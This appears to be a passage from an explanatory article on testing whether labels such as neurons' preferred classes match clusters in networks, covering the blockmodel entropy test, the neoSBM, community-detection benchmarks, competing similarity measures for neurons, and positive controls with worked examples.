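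The No Free Lunch theorem averages performance over every possible problem, including arbitrary pairings of networks and groups that no one would study, and gives each equal weight. Clustering can therefore still be useful, and one algorithm can still be the best for trained neural networks. But success on friendship networks is little evidence of success on neurons, so researchers need to test an algorithm on networks like the ones they study.

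### Testing the labels without clustering

One of two tools that Peel and colleagues propose can help to identify irrelevant labels. The blockmodel entropy significance test skips the clustering and asks whether the labels help to describe the network's links. It groups the nodes by label and measures the fraction $\omega$ of possible links that exist within each group and between each pair of groups. The entropy of one possible link, in bits, is

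$$h(\omega) = -\omega\log_2\omega - (1-\omega)\log_2(1-\omega)$$

and the entropy of the network is the sum over all pairs of nodes. A low total means that the labels make the links easier to predict. The researcher then shuffles the labels many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as the real one.

Suppose that of 40 neurons, 20 prefer one class and 20 prefer another. Of the 380 pairs that share a class, 20% are linked, compared with 10% of the other 400 pairs. The entropy of the links given the classes is 380 × 0.722 + 400 × 0.469, or about 462 bits. If we ignore the classes, it is about 473 bits. Shuffled classes would typically save only one or two bits, so a saving of 11 bits is good evidence that the classes are related to the links.

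The test can also support the conclusion that labels are irrelevant. In nine networks of malaria genes, knowing which parasite a gene came from did not significantly improve the description of the links. One of the nine p-values was 0.020, but if the labels were irrelevant, at least one of nine tests would produce a p-value that low about 17% of the time.

However, the result depends on the model. In a network of lawyers who gave each other advice, gender had a p-value of 0.010 with the ordinary SBM but 0.205 with the degree-corrected version. A researcher should therefore choose the model before testing the labels.

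### From the labels to the best-fitting groups

The second tool, the neoSBM, can show whether labels and clusters capture different aspects of a network. It starts with every node in the group given by its label, then lets the model move nodes to other groups at a price. The model maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SBM}} + q\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SBM}}$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the groups fit the links, and *q* is the number of nodes released from their labels. When $\theta$ is 0.01, releasing a node is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by at least 4.6. The price falls to 2.2 when $\theta$ is 0.1 and to zero when it is 0.5.

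The researcher raises $\theta$ gradually and plots the fit. A steady improvement suggests that the best groups refine the labels. If the fit stays level and then jumps, the labels were close to a good division other than the best one. Starting from the karate club's factions, the model first frees one member from its faction label, then keeps the same division until it jumps to one between leaders and followers.

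A smooth path does not show that the labels are relevant. In the lawyers' friendship network, the path from the lawyers' law schools to the best groups was smooth, while the path from their offices passed through another good division. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is more closely associated with the network's large-scale structure than office is, and describe both sets of labels as relevant. But in their entropy test with the same kind of model, law school had a p-value of 0.134. Random labels might also give a smooth path, because they are unlikely to be near a good division. It makes sense to use the neoSBM only on labels that have passed the entropy test.

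### Using these tools on a neural network's weights

Neither tool would work on most weight graphs without changes. In a fully connected network, every possible link between neighbouring layers exists. If the test uses only the presence or absence of links, the labels can't help predict them, and every shuffle gives the same entropy as the real labels. The researcher therefore has to prune the weak connections or use a model that includes connection strengths.

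The layers are another obstacle because they explain most of the pattern of links, so an ordinary blockmodel would probably find the layers. To avoid this, the researcher could treat the neurons of each class in each layer as a separate group and shuffle only within layers. A degree-corrected model would also be safer because neurons differ greatly in their total connection strength.

Near-copies of neurons could also let meaningless classes pass the test, so the researcher should again shuffle the image labels instead of the neurons' labels.

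Peel and colleagues show that both tools can use other measures of fit, such as modularity, which makes a simpler test possible. A study that clusters neurons by normalized cut could calculate the cut for the preferred classes and compare it with the cuts for shuffled image labels. This would test the classes directly against the connections, without a blockmodel.

### Did the algorithm miss the labels?

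Poor matches between clusters and labels are common outside neural networks. Hric and colleagues ran about ten community-detection methods on 16 datasets, the largest with about five million nodes. For each method and dataset, they reported the highest NMI among all levels of grouping the method returned, which favours the methods.

The scores were fairly high on small, popular test networks such as the karate club. On large networks they rarely exceeded 0.3, and on some they were below 0.1. The exception was a network of products often bought together on Amazon, whose labels form a hierarchy with 11 levels, which gave the methods more chances to match one level. The methods would have seemed much better in research that relied on the small networks.

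The clusters might have differed from the labels because the search failed to find a division with higher modularity. To check this, the researchers used a network of 46,676 parts of the internet, labelled by country. The countries had a modularity of 0.38, while the groups found by Louvain had a much higher modularity of 0.52. Louvain searches for high modularity, so a failed search does not explain why its groups differed from the countries. The researchers could not repeat the check on the other large networks because the labelled groups in those networks overlap.

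The same check takes only a few lines of code for neurons. The researcher calculates the clustering method's objective for the grouping by preferred class, using the same number of groups as the clustering. If the classes score better than the clusters, the algorithm missed a better solution. If they score worse, a more thorough search won't improve the match, although a different objective might. A study that reports a poor match should include this comparison.

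### One layer can have several good divisions

The choice of objective includes the choice of what makes two neurons similar. Lange and colleagues compared four ways to measure similarity:

| | What drives the neurons | What the neurons affect |
|---|---|---|
| Measures based on covariance, or closely related to it | Whether their activations rise and fall together across images | Whether the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the other |
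| Measures of sensitivity | Whether they respond to the same small changes in the pixels | Whether small changes in them alter the same outputs |

They used each measure with and without rescaling, giving eight in total. For each of the eight, they divided every layer into the clusters that gave the highest modularity, then compared the clusters from every pair of measures.

The two columns could disagree because neurons that respond to the same inputs can affect different outputs. Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer respond identically to vertical strokes, but one connects only to the output for "1" and the other only to the output for "7". Their activations are perfectly correlated, so they are as similar as possible when compared by what drives them. But their output weights for "1" and "7" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is zero, so they have no similarity when compared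 by what they affect.

Lange and colleagues kept the 249 of their 270 digit networks that were at least 80% accurate. They also trained 45 wider networks and 45 deeper ones. In all three sets, the clusters agreed well within each column but little between columns. The paper shows the agreement scores only as colours in heat maps, so the gap is hard to quantify. The researchers had expected all the measures to give roughly the same result.

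Two nearly identical measures of similarity can still produce different clusters, because a graph may have many divisions with nearly equal modularity. To check for this, Lange and colleagues took the clusters found with one measure and calculated their modularity under another. The clusters generally scored poorly under the other measure, so the measures themselves differ.

Much of the agreement among the measures of what neurons affect was already present in untrained networks, whereas the measures of what drives neurons agreed only after training. Training slightly increased the agreement between the two groups of measures. The researchers caution that digit recognition may have no natural modules, and the two kinds of cluster might agree better in larger networks trained on more structured tasks.

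At least in these networks, the neurons in one layer can be clustered in two defensible ways. If the two clusterings have an ARI of 0.1 with each other, labels that match the first perfectly will score only 0.1 against the second.

### Would the method have found a real match?

A study that finds no match between clusters and labels needs evidence that its method could have found one. A positive control provides this evidence by applying the method to a case where a match is known to exist.

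Saha and colleagues' experiment includes a comparison of this kind. The neuron-level test that found nothing in the tanh networks found a double dissociation in the softplus networks, so it does not always fail. Hric and colleagues included an artificial network of 1,000 nodes with built-in groups, and it gave their highest scores. But they reported only one strength of grouping, so their results do not show how faint the groups could be before the methods failed.

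To find that limit for neurons, a researcher can build networks with separate subtasks:

1. Place two digits side by side in each image, and train the network to name both.
2. Assign half of the hidden neurons to each digit, and restrict the connections between the halves.
3. Vary the restriction, so that the share of connection weight inside the halves ranges from 100% down to 50%, the level expected by chance.
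4. Train 20 networks at each level, cluster their neurons without using the assignments, and count how often the clusters match the halves significantly.

Suppose the method succeeds in all 20 networks when the separation is 90%, in 12 when it is 70%, and in one when it is 50%. One success in 20 is about what chance would produce. If the same method then finds nothing in an ordinary network of similar size, that is evidence against a separation as strong as 90%, but the method could easily have missed a separation of 70%. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

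The researcher should also remove each half in turn and check that performance drops only on that half's digit. Lange and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even very sparse connections between modules do not guarantee separate functions. Soligo and colleagues varied the strength of their penalty much as in step 3, but they did not assign neurons to modules in advance, so they had no known assignment against which to measure recovery.

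Label accuracy also matters. In their own control, Peel and colleagues varied the strength of two built-in groups and the share of nodes labeled correctly. The weaker the groups, the more accurate the labels had to be for a significant result.

Even perfect clusters can fail a test if the labels are poor. Suppose a layer has 64 independent neurons in two true groups of 32, and the algorithm recovers both groups exactly. The table shows how often a permutation test would detect the match:

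| Neurons with the correct label | Average ARI | Chance that *p* is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 3% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 30% |
| 65% | 0.09 | 61% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.36 | Over 99% |

With 60% of the labels correct, the study would miss a real relation about 70% of the time.

A control that takes less work adds an artificial signal to the network under study. The researcher picks a random group of neurons, slightly raises their stored activations on all cat images, and repeats the analysis, including the clustering. Increasing the signal step by step shows how strong a cat cluster must be before the method detects it. This control keeps the network's real correlations, which an artificial network may lack. But a uniform increase on every cat image is probably easier to detect than a natural cat cluster, so the control may make the method look more sensitive than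 it is.
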